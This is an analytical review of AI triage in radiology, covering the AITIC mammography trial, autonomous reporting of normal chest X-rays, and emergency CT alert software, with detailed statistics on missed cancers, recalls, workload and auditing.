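The trial grew out of a simulation by the same group. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports that, in records of nearly 16,000 examinations, the software could have spared radiologists more than 70% of the scans without reducing sensitivity. The team then tested the idea in routine screening of 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 between March 2022 and January 2024. Ordinary digital mammography was used for 17,333 women and tomosynthesis, the layered 3D form, for 13,968.

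OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the fullest account of the method. Each woman's scan went through both strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it independently and without software. In the AI strategy, Transpara scored it first, and two radiologists read it only if the score was 8 or higher. A woman was diagnosed if either strategy found a cancer.

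This paired design needs far fewer women than a trial with separate groups. MASAI compared separate groups, so its analysis had to allow for one group having more cancers by chance. AITIC applied both strategies to the same women, so the comparison depends only on the cancers that one strategy detected and the other missed. It found a 15.2% rise in detection, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6% to 24.4%. If the same counts had come from two separate groups of 31,301 women, the interval would have run from roughly −5% to +39%, and the rise could have been due to chance.

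### More cancers and more recalls

A conference abstract by the trial team, in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*, covers a third arrangement. It estimates what would have happened if only one radiologist had read each scan that the software did not clear.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy, two readers | AI strategy, one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 | 11,384 |
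| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | 190 |
| Women recalled | 1,501 | 1,723 | 1,082 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 1,303 | 1,495 | 892 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% |

With two readers, the AI strategy raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and cut readings by 63.6%. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. In total, 192 more healthy women were recalled and 30 more cancers were found, or about six more healthy women recalled for each additional cancer.

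The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a 5% relative rise in recalls. The trial abstract, reproduced in Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), gives a confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6% for the rise. The whole interval is above the limit, and the abstract reports that recall was "not noninferior". Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly reported that recall had achieved noninferiority. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, called the rise statistically insignificant, although the interval lies well above zero.

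Córdoba's way of double reading probably made the rise larger, because either radiologist can recall a woman and there is no consensus conference to dismiss weak cases, as there was in PRAIM. The column for one reader shows that without the second reader, the AI strategy would have found 38 fewer cancers, which is slightly fewer in total than standard reading found, though it would have recalled far fewer healthy women.

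As in MASAI, the saving in time is probably smaller than the saving in readings. According to the trial's registry entry, as copied on Syfrah's site, the team planned to measure workload as reading time, using a timed sample of 500 cases for each strategy, but the published figure counts readings. In a Dutch laboratory study from the same conference session, 12 radiologists working without software spent an average of 25 seconds on scans that an AI system rated low risk, compared with 29 seconds across the whole set.

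### The women who gained and the women who lost

The two strategies together found 252 cancers, but not in the same women.

| | Found by AI strategy | Missed by AI strategy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by standard reading | 174 | 24 | 198 |
| Missed by standard reading | 54 | Unknown | Unknown |
| All | 228 | Unknown | Unknown |

The net gain of 30 detected cancers is therefore 54 women better off minus 24 worse off. If Córdoba had used only the AI strategy, those 24 women would have received a normal result despite having cancer.

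Of the 24 missed cancers, 13 were in scans that the software had passed to two radiologists, neither of whom recalled the woman. The software had given the other 11 scans a low score, so nobody read them. OncoDaily describes most of these 11 cancers as subtle. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 91% of them (10 of the 11). A single radiologist reading the low-risk scans, as in MASAI, would on average have found about six of the 11 (half of those ten, plus the one both readers saw).

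ScreenPoint compares these 11 cancers with the 54 that radiologists missed without the software, but leaves out 13 others that the AI strategy missed. The correct comparison for the whole strategy is 24 against 54, which still favours the software, but by much less.

The 11 cancers were 5.6% of those that standard reading found, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 3% to 10%. In PRAIM's control group, 2.1% of detected cancers were in scans that Vara's software had tagged normal. The filter's negative predictive value was 99.94%, but clearing the same number of scans at random would have given 99.2%.

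The cancers gained and lost may also differ in how much they matter. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ ones, or about 16 and 14 extra cases. Nearly half the net gain was therefore in situ, so overdiagnosis is possible here too. The AI strategy also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Subtracting the 24 cancers lost from the 54 gained gives every cancer equal weight, although leaving an invasive cancer unread could harm a woman more than finding harmless DCIS would help another.

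### Mammography and tomosynthesis

Almost all the net benefit went to women who had ordinary mammography, while most of the filter's misses were in women who had tomosynthesis.

| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Reduction in readings | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Change in cancers found | +1.6 per 1,000 | Stable |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Stable |
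| Cancers missed in unread scans | 2 | 9 |
| Unread scans per missed cancer | About 5,400 | About 1,000 |

A rise of 1.6 per 1,000 in the mammography group is about 28 cancers, so tomosynthesis accounts for only two or three of the net gain. Since the filter alone lost nine cancers in the tomosynthesis group, the AI strategy must have found at least 11 there that standard reading missed. "Stable" detection therefore means that the number of women diagnosed barely changed, although some of the women were different. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* wrongly describes the results as consistent across the two kinds of scan.

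The mammography figure is close to the one from MASAI, where a radiologist found one cancer in about every 5,100 low-risk scans. The tomosynthesis figure is much worse. If the filter were equally good at both, a split as uneven as two against nine would occur by chance only about three times in 100.

That doesn't prove the software reads tomosynthesis badly. A filter's miss is discovered only if a radiologist finds the cancer, and the layered images of tomosynthesis can reveal tumours that overlapping tissue hides on an ordinary mammogram. Some women with low-risk mammograms may have had equally subtle cancers that nobody saw. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations in which a similar filter could have cut reading by about 70% and missed only 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.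 The Córdoba team has called for more research on AI in tomosynthesis.

### Nobody relied on the filter

AITIC shows which scans an autonomous filter would have cleared, but a human still read every woman's scan. That was the right way to protect the participants, and it makes the trial closer to a very good simulation than to a test of autonomy. Unlike in PRAIM's simulation of unread scans, radiologists in AITIC made fresh decisions on the remaining scans, and two others checked every scan that the software cleared.

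The radiologists in the AI strategy knew which scans they were reading and knew that ordinary reading was there as a backup. Cancer was also more common in the scans they read, with about one known case in every 47 scans instead of one in every 124. That may have made them more alert, and perhaps more willing to recall women. A real autonomous programme would still give radiologists scans with a higher rate of cancer, but it would not have ordinary reading as a backup.

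Interval cancers also can't show which strategy is safer. A woman diagnosed between screens had received a normal result from both strategies, so her cancer counts equally against each. A woman whose cancer was found by only one strategy was treated, so nobody can tell whether, under the other, it would have caused symptoms before the next screen, been found at that screen or never caused any harm. MASAI could compare interval cancers because it used each strategy on a separate group of women.

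Follow-up could still show how many interval cancers arose in women whose scans the software had cleared, but the researchers do not appear to have published any. The registry lists the end of the study as 11 January 2024, the day of the last screening visit, so the last women were due for their next screen around January 2026.

The trial also took place at one centre, used mammography machines from one manufacturer, and excluded women with breast implants or symptoms. A filter in general use would need a rule for groups of women it was not tested on.

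### Is it reasonable to leave the scans unread?

The team argues for adopting the AI strategy because it misses fewer cancers than radiologists working without the software, and concludes that it "could be a safe and effective screening strategy". Of the 252 known cancers, the AI strategy found 90% and standard reading 79%. A woman can't know beforehand whether she will be among the 54 or the 24, so she would have good reason to choose the AI strategy if she could accept a higher chance of a false alarm.

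As in MASAI, the extra detections cannot have come from the reading that was skipped. A programme could instead give radiologists the same AI support and still have them read the low-risk scans. If they had found the same 11 cancers there, the total would have been 239 instead of 228. Córdoba had used a similar approach, AI-supported double reading, in the year before the trial, and Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. Compared with AI-supported reading of every scan, the filter reduces work but detects no additional cancers and could miss up to 11.

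The better argument for the filter is the amount of work it saves. The low-risk scans took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer found. At the 50 readings an hour that the MASAI team assumed, a radiologist would spend about 72 hours per cancer. Standard reading as a whole found one cancer for every 316 readings, so the same time spent on women who would otherwise go unscreened might find about 11. Where radiologists are scarce and screening is behind schedule, leaving low-risk scans unread could save more women than it harms. The argument is much weaker where the programme has enough readers or would use the time for something else.

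Monitoring the filter is also harder, because a programme that adopted the AI strategy would lose the standard reading that exposed the filter's mistakes in AITIC. The researchers, quoted in Radiology Business, say such a programme would first need automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the software's performance. Radiologists could read a random sample of cleared scans, but at the rate in Córdoba they would have to read about 18,000 to find ten cancers, so the filter could get noticeably worse before the sample showed it.

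Patients may also object. Researchers in Dublin surveyed 1,500 people at a hospital clinic for breast symptoms and reported the results in the same conference session as the Córdoba abstract. On average, respondents supported AI as an aid to radiologists but disapproved of it as the only reader, and they preferred a human reader even if the AI were more accurate. Women invited to routine screening might answer differently, but a programme that leaves scans without a human reader would at least have to tell them so.

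The trial team has links with the manufacturer, ScreenPoint. The 2023 Córdoba paper lists the company among its affiliations, and MedImaging's *Mammography AI Could Sharply Reduce Radiology Workload* (2021) describes the earlier simulation as joint work with it. The conference abstract places Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz, one of the trial's five authors, in Nijmegen, the Dutch city where ScreenPoint has its headquarters, so he may well work for the company. The abstract declares no funding, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* lists Maimónides, a public research institute in Córdoba, as the organisation behind the trial. These links are a reason to want an independent group to repeat the result, though they don't undermine the counts.

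ScreenPoint Medical's marketing claims more than the data support. Its *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* says the AI strategy cut workload "without negative clinical implications", but omits the 192 additional healthy women recalled and the 11 cancers in unread scans. In its article on the trial, however, ScreenPoint acknowledges that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers using Transpara to rule out scans without a radiologist. A product certified for this use would still have to comply with any national rule that a doctor must read each scan.

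## Chest X-rays: reports of "normal" issued by software

Radiologists in AITIC still read every mammogram that the filter cleared. For chest X-rays, the Lithuanian company Oxipit has had European approval since 2022 for ChestLink, software that writes a finished "normal" report with no radiologist involved. In several European tests, such software cleared roughly 8% to 20% of chest films and missed few serious abnormalities. But radiologists also reported on the films in those tests, and hardly any published evidence shows what happens to patients when no radiologist reports on their films.

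### What "normal" means on a chest X-ray

Chest X-ray software may look for more than a hundred findings, while a mammogram filter looks only for breast cancer. Many of these findings, such as a healed rib fracture or a worn spine, usually don't change the patient's treatment.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. A film that is normal for an elderly patient with long-standing lung disease would be abnormal for a healthy young one. After an operation, a radiologist has to distinguish expected changes from those that need urgent treatment. Some studies count a film as normal only if it shows no abnormality, while others also allow minor findings from a predefined list. A broader definition lets the software clear more films and makes it appear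 to miss fewer abnormalities.

A correct "normal" report can still mislead when the patient needs more tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan. X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. A radiologist who has read the doctor's request can recommend the CT scan in the report. Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, acknowledges in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* that radiologists know the patient's history, while its software uses only the image.

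False reassurance could delay a lung cancer patient's diagnosis by months. In the trial that UCLH Biomedical Research Centre describes, the median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the radiologist had judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when neither had detected the cancer.

### How ChestLink works

ChestLink accepts only films of adults standing upright, taken with the X-rays passing from back to front. If it classifies a film as normal with high confidence, it issues the report. Otherwise the film goes to a radiologist as usual. Oxipit tuned the software to catch nearly every abnormality, so it also sends radiologists most of the normal films.

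According to MedImaging's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays Without Radiologist Involvement*, hospitals ran ChestLink under supervision on more than 500,000 X-rays before its approval, and the software could reduce daily reporting by 15% to 40%.

Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, tested ChestLink on 9,579 old films of primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. One of the five authors worked for Oxipit. ChestLink classified 1,701 films as normal. A second program searched the radiologists' original reports for abnormalities, and after the researchers removed that program's mistakes, 156 of the 1,701 films had a report describing something abnormal. Two radiologists among the authors reviewed these 156 films and judged that only nine showed anything significant.

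| What counts as an error | Errors among 1,701 cleared films | Share of cleared films | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality in the original report | 156 | 9.2% | 96.9% |
| Only findings judged significant on review | 9 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

The software's output is the same in both rows. The 147 films that the two radiologists reclassified showed findings such as healed rib fractures, slight thickening of the lining of the lungs and small areas of collapsed lung. The nine remaining errors were four slightly enlarged hearts, four slight shadows that might have been mild pneumonia, and one small collection of fluid. Keski-Filppula and colleagues consider the risk to these patients negligible, which is probably fair for most of them in primary care.

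The 99.8% is still too high. The radiologists reviewed only the films on which ChestLink and the original report disagreed, so a healed fracture that both had called abnormal still counted as significant disease that the software had caught. They also classed findings visible only from the side as insignificant, because this version of ChestLink analysed only the frontal image. The researchers had no CT scans or follow-up to reveal abnormalities that both the original radiologist and the software had missed, so these would have counted as correct "normals".

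The choice of definition had a similar effect in a larger British test. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a test of ChestLink on 82,761 films by Sonam Vadera and colleagues in Birmingham. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of the 37,048 films that clinicians had reported as normal. It also called 426 films normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, but the team judged only 15 of these disagreements clinically significant, or about one for every 650 films cleared.

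### The Danish studies

Louis Plesner, a radiologist in Copenhagen, led two studies that compared software with radiologists' routine reports. Both used chest X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. The software and X-rays are now several years old, but the studies remain useful because specialist chest radiologists reread every X-ray, including those that both the software and the original report had called normal.

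*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,529 patients. Specialists found an abnormality on 1,100 of the X-rays and none on the other 429.

| | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any abnormality | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Sensitivity for critical abnormalities | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |

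The software's one critical miss was a very faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. The original report had also missed the pneumonia, which a CT scan revealed a few hours later.

The software achieved this sensitivity by clearing only 120 of the 429 normal films (28.0%), or 7.8% of all films. It sent the other 309 to radiologists, along with nearly all the abnormal ones. A radiologist who flagged that many normal films would be of little use, so the comparison doesn't show that the software reads films better. Some of the radiologists' apparent misses may also have been old or harmless changes that they chose not to report.

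Of the 130 films the software cleared, 10 had some abnormality. That rate is far higher than in breast screening because 72% of the Danish films were abnormal. The software cleared a larger share of outpatient films, 11.6%, and the share should be even higher in routine health checks.

The 2024 study *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, adapted a different product for an unapproved use. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* identifies it as Annalise.ai's Enterprise CXR. The software can detect up to 124 findings, 39 of which the company considers unremarkable. For each film, the software scored the other 85, and the highest score served as the probability that the film was "remarkable". Two specialists judged 1,231 of the 1,961 films remarkable and the other 730 unremarkable, including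 films with minor changes that radiologists normally ignore.

### How many films to clear

Plesner and colleagues calculated how many of the 730 unremarkable films the software could clear at different thresholds. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake | Share of cleared films that were mistakes |
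|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | About 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | About 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | About 25 | 6% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% spares radiologists another 165 normal films but adds about 11 misses, or one miss for every 15 normal films removed. Lowering it further to 98.0% removes only 41 more normal films and adds about 12 misses, or one for every three to four films. This second reduction is not worthwhile unless the extra misses are trivial. Including the abnormal films it misses, the software would remove about 18% of all films from radiologists' workload at 99.0% sensitivity and about 21% at 98.0%.

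A hospital's results would probably differ somewhat from these, because the researchers set the thresholds on the same films they used to measure performance, and the 99.9% setting depends on a single missed film.

The seriousness of the misses matters as well as their number. In their reports, the radiologists had missed 158 of the remarkable films, a sensitivity of 87.2%. Plesner's team set the software to miss the same number. A specialist then graded how serious each missed finding was, without knowing whether the software or the radiologist had missed it.

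| Missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

A miss was "critical" if the specialist would phone the referring doctor at once, check whether the doctor already knew, or state in the report that the patient needed another scan. The software made nearly twice as many critical misses, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists interpret a film in light of the patient's condition, which software does not do. A radiologist who knows why a patient came in will presumably look hardest for the most dangerous possibilities.

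Software that matches radiologists' overall sensitivity would therefore be more dangerous than they are. The Danish team had to set the software's sensitivity to at least 95.4% to bring its rate of critical misses down to the radiologists' 1.1%. That setting may still be too low. RSNA describes a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a harmless patch on the lining of the lung. The radiologist had sent her for a CT scan, but the software would have cleared her X-ray at 98.0% sensitivity. At 99.0%, it would have passed the X-ray to a radiologist.

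### The January 2026 evidence review

Vasilev and colleagues pooled 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest films from abnormal ones. They estimated sensitivity at 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%) and reported that the software cleared an average of 42.3% of films, with a range of 15.0% to 99.8% across the studies.

The average means little because it gives a dataset of 810 films the same weight as one of 1.3 million. The review calls it a weighted average, but it is the plain mean of the figures for the 12 datasets in the 11 studies. Weighting by the number of films would raise it to about 77%, almost entirely because of three very large studies. The lower end of the range is also wrong, because the review gives 28.0% as the share of all films cleared in Plesner's 2023 study, when it was the share of normal films cleared.

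The pooled specificity of 94.8% is even less reliable. In nine of the 12 datasets, specificity was between 28% and 79%. One of the other three datasets is from a British study by Dyer and colleagues, for which the review lists a specificity of 98.3%. Specificity here is the percentage of normal films that the software clears, and Keski-Filppula and colleagues report that Dyer's software cleared only 24.9% of the films that radiologists had confirmed as normal.

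The share of films cleared probably varies mostly with who was X-rayed. The software cleared 99.8% of films in an Indian study where only 0.3% were abnormal, and 71.5% of those from people applying for visas to the United Arab Emirates. It usually cleared a much smaller share of hospital patients' films. Software can clear a high share of films and still miss many abnormal ones. In the Indian study, it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal films, although its negative predictive value was 99.9%.

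Sensitivity ranged from 66.7% to 99.9% in the three general-population studies alone. The difference between hospital patients and the general population therefore can't explain all the variation in accuracy, although it does in the reviewers' statistical model. The studies also used different thresholds and definitions of "normal".

The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low and judge five of the 11 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only two were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the test in advance and ran the software on new films as they arrived. Vasilev and colleagues still conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice. They give particular weight to a study that several of them ran, which covered 575,549 films from preventive check-ups in Moscow. The software cleared 54.8% of those films, and costs fell by 43.7% over five months.

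The Moscow result is impressive if it holds up. The software missed 290 abnormal films, or about one in 1,100 of those it cleared. But the review lists no false alarms among 315,201 normal films, which is hard to believe for a filter that also catches 99.9% of abnormalities. The reviewers calculated most of these counts from other published figures, so the zero may result from their method rather than the software's performance. An independent group should repeat the study before other countries rely on it.

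### Little evidence from live use

The best recent prospective evidence is a British study in which the software's results did not affect patients' care. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of the Annalise software on 63,083 chest X-rays of adults at five National Health Service hospital sites over 12 months. The software classified 12,422 of them (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 35%.

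About 750 of the software's "normal" results conflicted with the original reports. In 412 of these cases, the program that classified the reports had made a mistake. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly abnormalities that were subtle or partly hidden by other structures. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 films. But the software can only miss something on a film it labels normal, so the rate that matters to a patient with a "normal" report from software is 31 out of 12,422, which is 0.25%, or about one in 400.

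The software did not harm those 31 patients, because radiologists or other trained staff read the films anyway. For the same reason, the study can't show how a hospital would work if no person read them. Requesting doctors might order more CT scans after an automatic report, or they might trust the report too much.

Companies have announced several uses of chest X-ray software, most of which keep a human reader. A hospital in Cyprus chose Oxipit's products to detect abnormalities, prioritise films and draft reports for radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*. The radiology team at Kettering General Hospital in England assesses each film after the software has analysed it, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*.

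Little has been published about fully autonomous use. Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now* said in 2022 that hospitals would probably begin using ChestLink this way in early 2023. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, later chose the software. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks*, a reposted company announcement, says the software can report on 26% of the clinic's films but gives no figures on missed disease. Sectra's *Oxipit* says that Sectra, a larger medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, in April 2026.

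Doctors who have tested ChestLink are cautious. Aditya Kale, who led a Birmingham evaluation of about 140,000 X-rays, says in Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale* that deploying it fully now "might be a step too far". He would first run the software alongside routine reporting, as Storey's team did.

### Checking the filter when nobody reads the films

If software issues the report alone, no radiologist checks the film for mistakes, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films it clears. They doubt that hospitals could rely on staff to report errors they come across, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

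Random rereading works, but it takes a lot of films. Suppose radiologists reread 3,000 cleared films and find no errors. If the software's true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^3,000. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05
- p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

If a large audit of n films finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. After an audit of 3,000 films with no errors, the true miss rate could still be up to about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service clearing 12,422 films a year, as Storey's five sites would have done, would miss abnormalities in about 12 patients a year.

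Detecting a decline is also slow. At the British rate of one significant miss in 400, an audit of 3,000 films would find seven or eight on average. If the miss rate doubled, the average would rise to 15. An alarm threshold of 13 misses would catch that change about three times in four and give a false alarm about once in 23 audits. But 3,000 films are nearly a quarter of what all five sites would have cleared in a year, and more than an average site would have cleared. Hospitals would have to pool their audits, and pooling could hide a fault at one of them, such as a new X-ray machine that the software handles badly.

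These calculations assume that the person rereading the films catches every abnormality. But the abnormalities the software misses are mostly subtle and very rare among cleared films, so a rereader would probably overlook some. If rereading caught only half of the software's misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as one in 500 even after an audit of 3,000 films found none.

Hospitals could also check which patients with cleared films later had an abnormal CT scan or a cancer diagnosis. This would catch some abnormalities that a person rereading only the X-ray could not see. But it takes time, as the median of 177 days in the UCLH trial suggests, and it would provide little information about patients who moved away or never had another scan.

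Vasilev and colleagues propose having a second, independent program analyse every film, with a human reading any that either program flags. They estimate that this would still save 40.4% of costs in Moscow. The second program should catch some errors, but they are too optimistic in expecting it to eliminate all the clinically significant ones, because both programs would probably tend to miss the same faint or hidden abnormalities.

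### Whether the saving justifies the risk

The main argument for autonomous reports is that too few people are available to write them. Nash and colleagues report that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and could have 40% fewer by 2028. An estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. Software can report a normal film in minutes, at any hour, which could free radiologists to read abnormal films or CT and MRI scans. A small chance of a missed abnormality may be worth accepting if the alternative is a report six weeks late.

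Supporters also point out that radiologists miss abnormalities. Plesner says in RSNA's 2024 release that the software could report more than 20% of films with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. This comparison is less favourable than it sounds because the errors in radiologists' reports come from all the films, and radiologists would still read most of them and make the same mistakes. As with mammograms, leaving films unread finds no extra disease, so detection can improve only if radiologists use the time they save well.

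Faster handling of X-rays may not help much. The UCLH trial tested software that moved abnormal films to the front of the queue. Among 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the software and 46 days without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Clearing normal films reduces the work instead of reordering it, but patients would still face the same wait for the next test.

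A small error rate can also affect many patients. Finland takes about 700,000 chest X-rays a year, according to Keski-Filppula and colleagues. If software cleared 20% of them and missed a significant finding in one of every 400 it cleared, as in the British hospitals, about 350 people a year would receive a "normal" report despite a significant finding. Kale warns that diseases and working practices differ between cities, so a rate measured in Birmingham may not hold in Glasgow. Nash and colleagues add that some studies have found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities.

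Patients seem reluctant too. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. Data protection law might give British patients a right to refuse it, and hospitals would then have to keep a separate process for human reading. The question is hypothetical for now, because British rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report.

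The argument for automatic reports is strongest for routine check-ups of people without symptoms, where most films are normal and a doctor is not relying on the report to decide what to do next. It is weakest for patients like the smoker with a cough. A hospital could send every film whose request gives cause for concern to a radiologist, whatever the software's score. Nash and colleagues would also let any doctor ask for a human reading. Storey and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach: moving films the software labels "normal" to the back of the queue. This would save no reading time, but a radiologist would eventually see the 31 films that the software got wrong.

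## Emergency CT: alerts that reorder the queue or catch missed bleeds and clots

Emergency CT software checks each new scan for a few urgent conditions, such as bleeding inside the skull or a clot in an artery of the lung, and moves suspected cases towards the front of the reading queue. It usually doesn't clear any scans as normal, and a radiologist still reads every one. Hospitals also run such software on routine scans to find disease that nobody was looking for, and the evidence for this second use is much better.

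### Triage and the search for unexpected disease

Radiologists normally read scans in the order they arrive, apart from emergencies that a doctor wants read at once. Triage software flags some scans to be read before the rest, as described in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). These products are meant to prioritise scans, not to diagnose. The FDA has cleared more than 87 of them, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Both papers come from FDA researchers.

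A doctor who orders a head CT after a fall usually wants to know about bleeding, so the radiologist looks for it. An AI flag can then only save time, unless the radiologist would have missed the bleed. An oncologist who orders a chest CT to see whether a tumour has shrunk has not asked about clots, and the timing of the contrast dye makes them harder to see. A flag on that scan may point to a clot that the radiologist would otherwise have overlooked.

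### Why moving one scan forward delays another

Suppose a radiologist has ten scans waiting and spends ten minutes on each. The fourth shows a bleed, but the software misses it. The software also wrongly flags the sixth, eighth and ninth scans, which move to the front of the queue.

| Scan, in order of arrival | Wait without software (minutes) | Wait with software (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 0, 10, 20 | 30, 40, 50 |
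| 4th (missed bleed) | 30 | 60 |
| 5th | 40 | 70 |
| 6th (false alert) | 50 | 0 |
| 7th | 60 | 80 |
| 8th (false alert) | 70 | 10 |
| 9th (false alert) | 80 | 20 |
| 10th | 90 | 90 |

The patient with the bleed waits 30 minutes longer. The ten waits total 450 minutes in both columns because reordering the queue creates no extra reading time.

If the software had flagged the bleed as well, the radiologist would have opened that scan first and the patient would have gained 30 minutes. Mastrianni and colleagues calculate that twelve cleared products for brain bleeds have an average sensitivity of 93.6% and specificity of 93.4%. At that sensitivity, about 94 of 100 patients in this position would gain half an hour and six would lose up to that much. The example also has far more false alerts than usual. At the average specificity, the software would falsely flag an average of 0.4 of the six scans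 behind the bleed, which would delay the patient by about four minutes. The delay from a miss grows with the length of the queue.

Patients with an urgent condition that the software doesn't look for may wait longer when it reorders the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue of brain scans with one radiologist and two programs, one for blocked arteries and one for subdural bleeds, which collect under the brain's outer lining. Patients with either condition waited less. Patients with subarachnoid bleeds, which spread over the brain's surface, waited considerably longer because neither program looked for these bleeds, even though the researchers had ranked them as more urgent than subdural ones. Nobody has yet checked the simulation against a real clinic that uses several programs at once.

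Thompson and colleagues show that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. Quiet departments save less because few scans are waiting ahead of a flagged one.

### Bleeds that radiologists already look for

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage et al., 2024) tested software for brain bleeds on 9,954 head CTs. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* identifies the hospital as the University of Alabama at Birmingham and the manufacturer as Aidoc. Radiologists worked without the software in May and June 2021, and with it from the end of September to early December.

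| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,716 | 6,238 |
| Scans with a bleed | 735 | 1,368 |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Average time to report a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Unaided radiologists missed only about 10 of the 735 bleeds, so even perfect software could have added little. The only significant difference in accuracy was a drop in specificity, with false alarms rising from about 2 to 7 per 1,000 scans without a bleed. Radiologists may have accepted some of the software's false alerts, though other things could have changed between the two periods.

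The alerts may have saved no time partly because of how they reached radiologists. Savage's hospital used a pop-up window. In *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020) report faster results for scans with bleeds when the software changed the order of the reading list. *Real-World Impact of an AI-Driven Teleradiology Workflow for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* also reports shorter delays in a network of emergency sites that send their scans to radiologists elsewhere.

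How long scans normally wait probably matters more. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compares how soon radiologists at one academic hospital opened flagged and unflagged head CTs. The median was 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 for unflagged ones in the emergency department, but 35 and 326 minutes for outpatients. *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* describes an early system, built by Arbabshirani and colleagues, that upgraded 60 routine head CTs to urgent and cut the median time to diagnosis from 512 minutes to 19.

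Faster reading may also matter least for patients on routine lists. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises a study by Bark and colleagues, which found that only 17 of 139 patients with a bleed would have gained 30 minutes or more. All 17 had routine scans, and none went on to emergency surgery.

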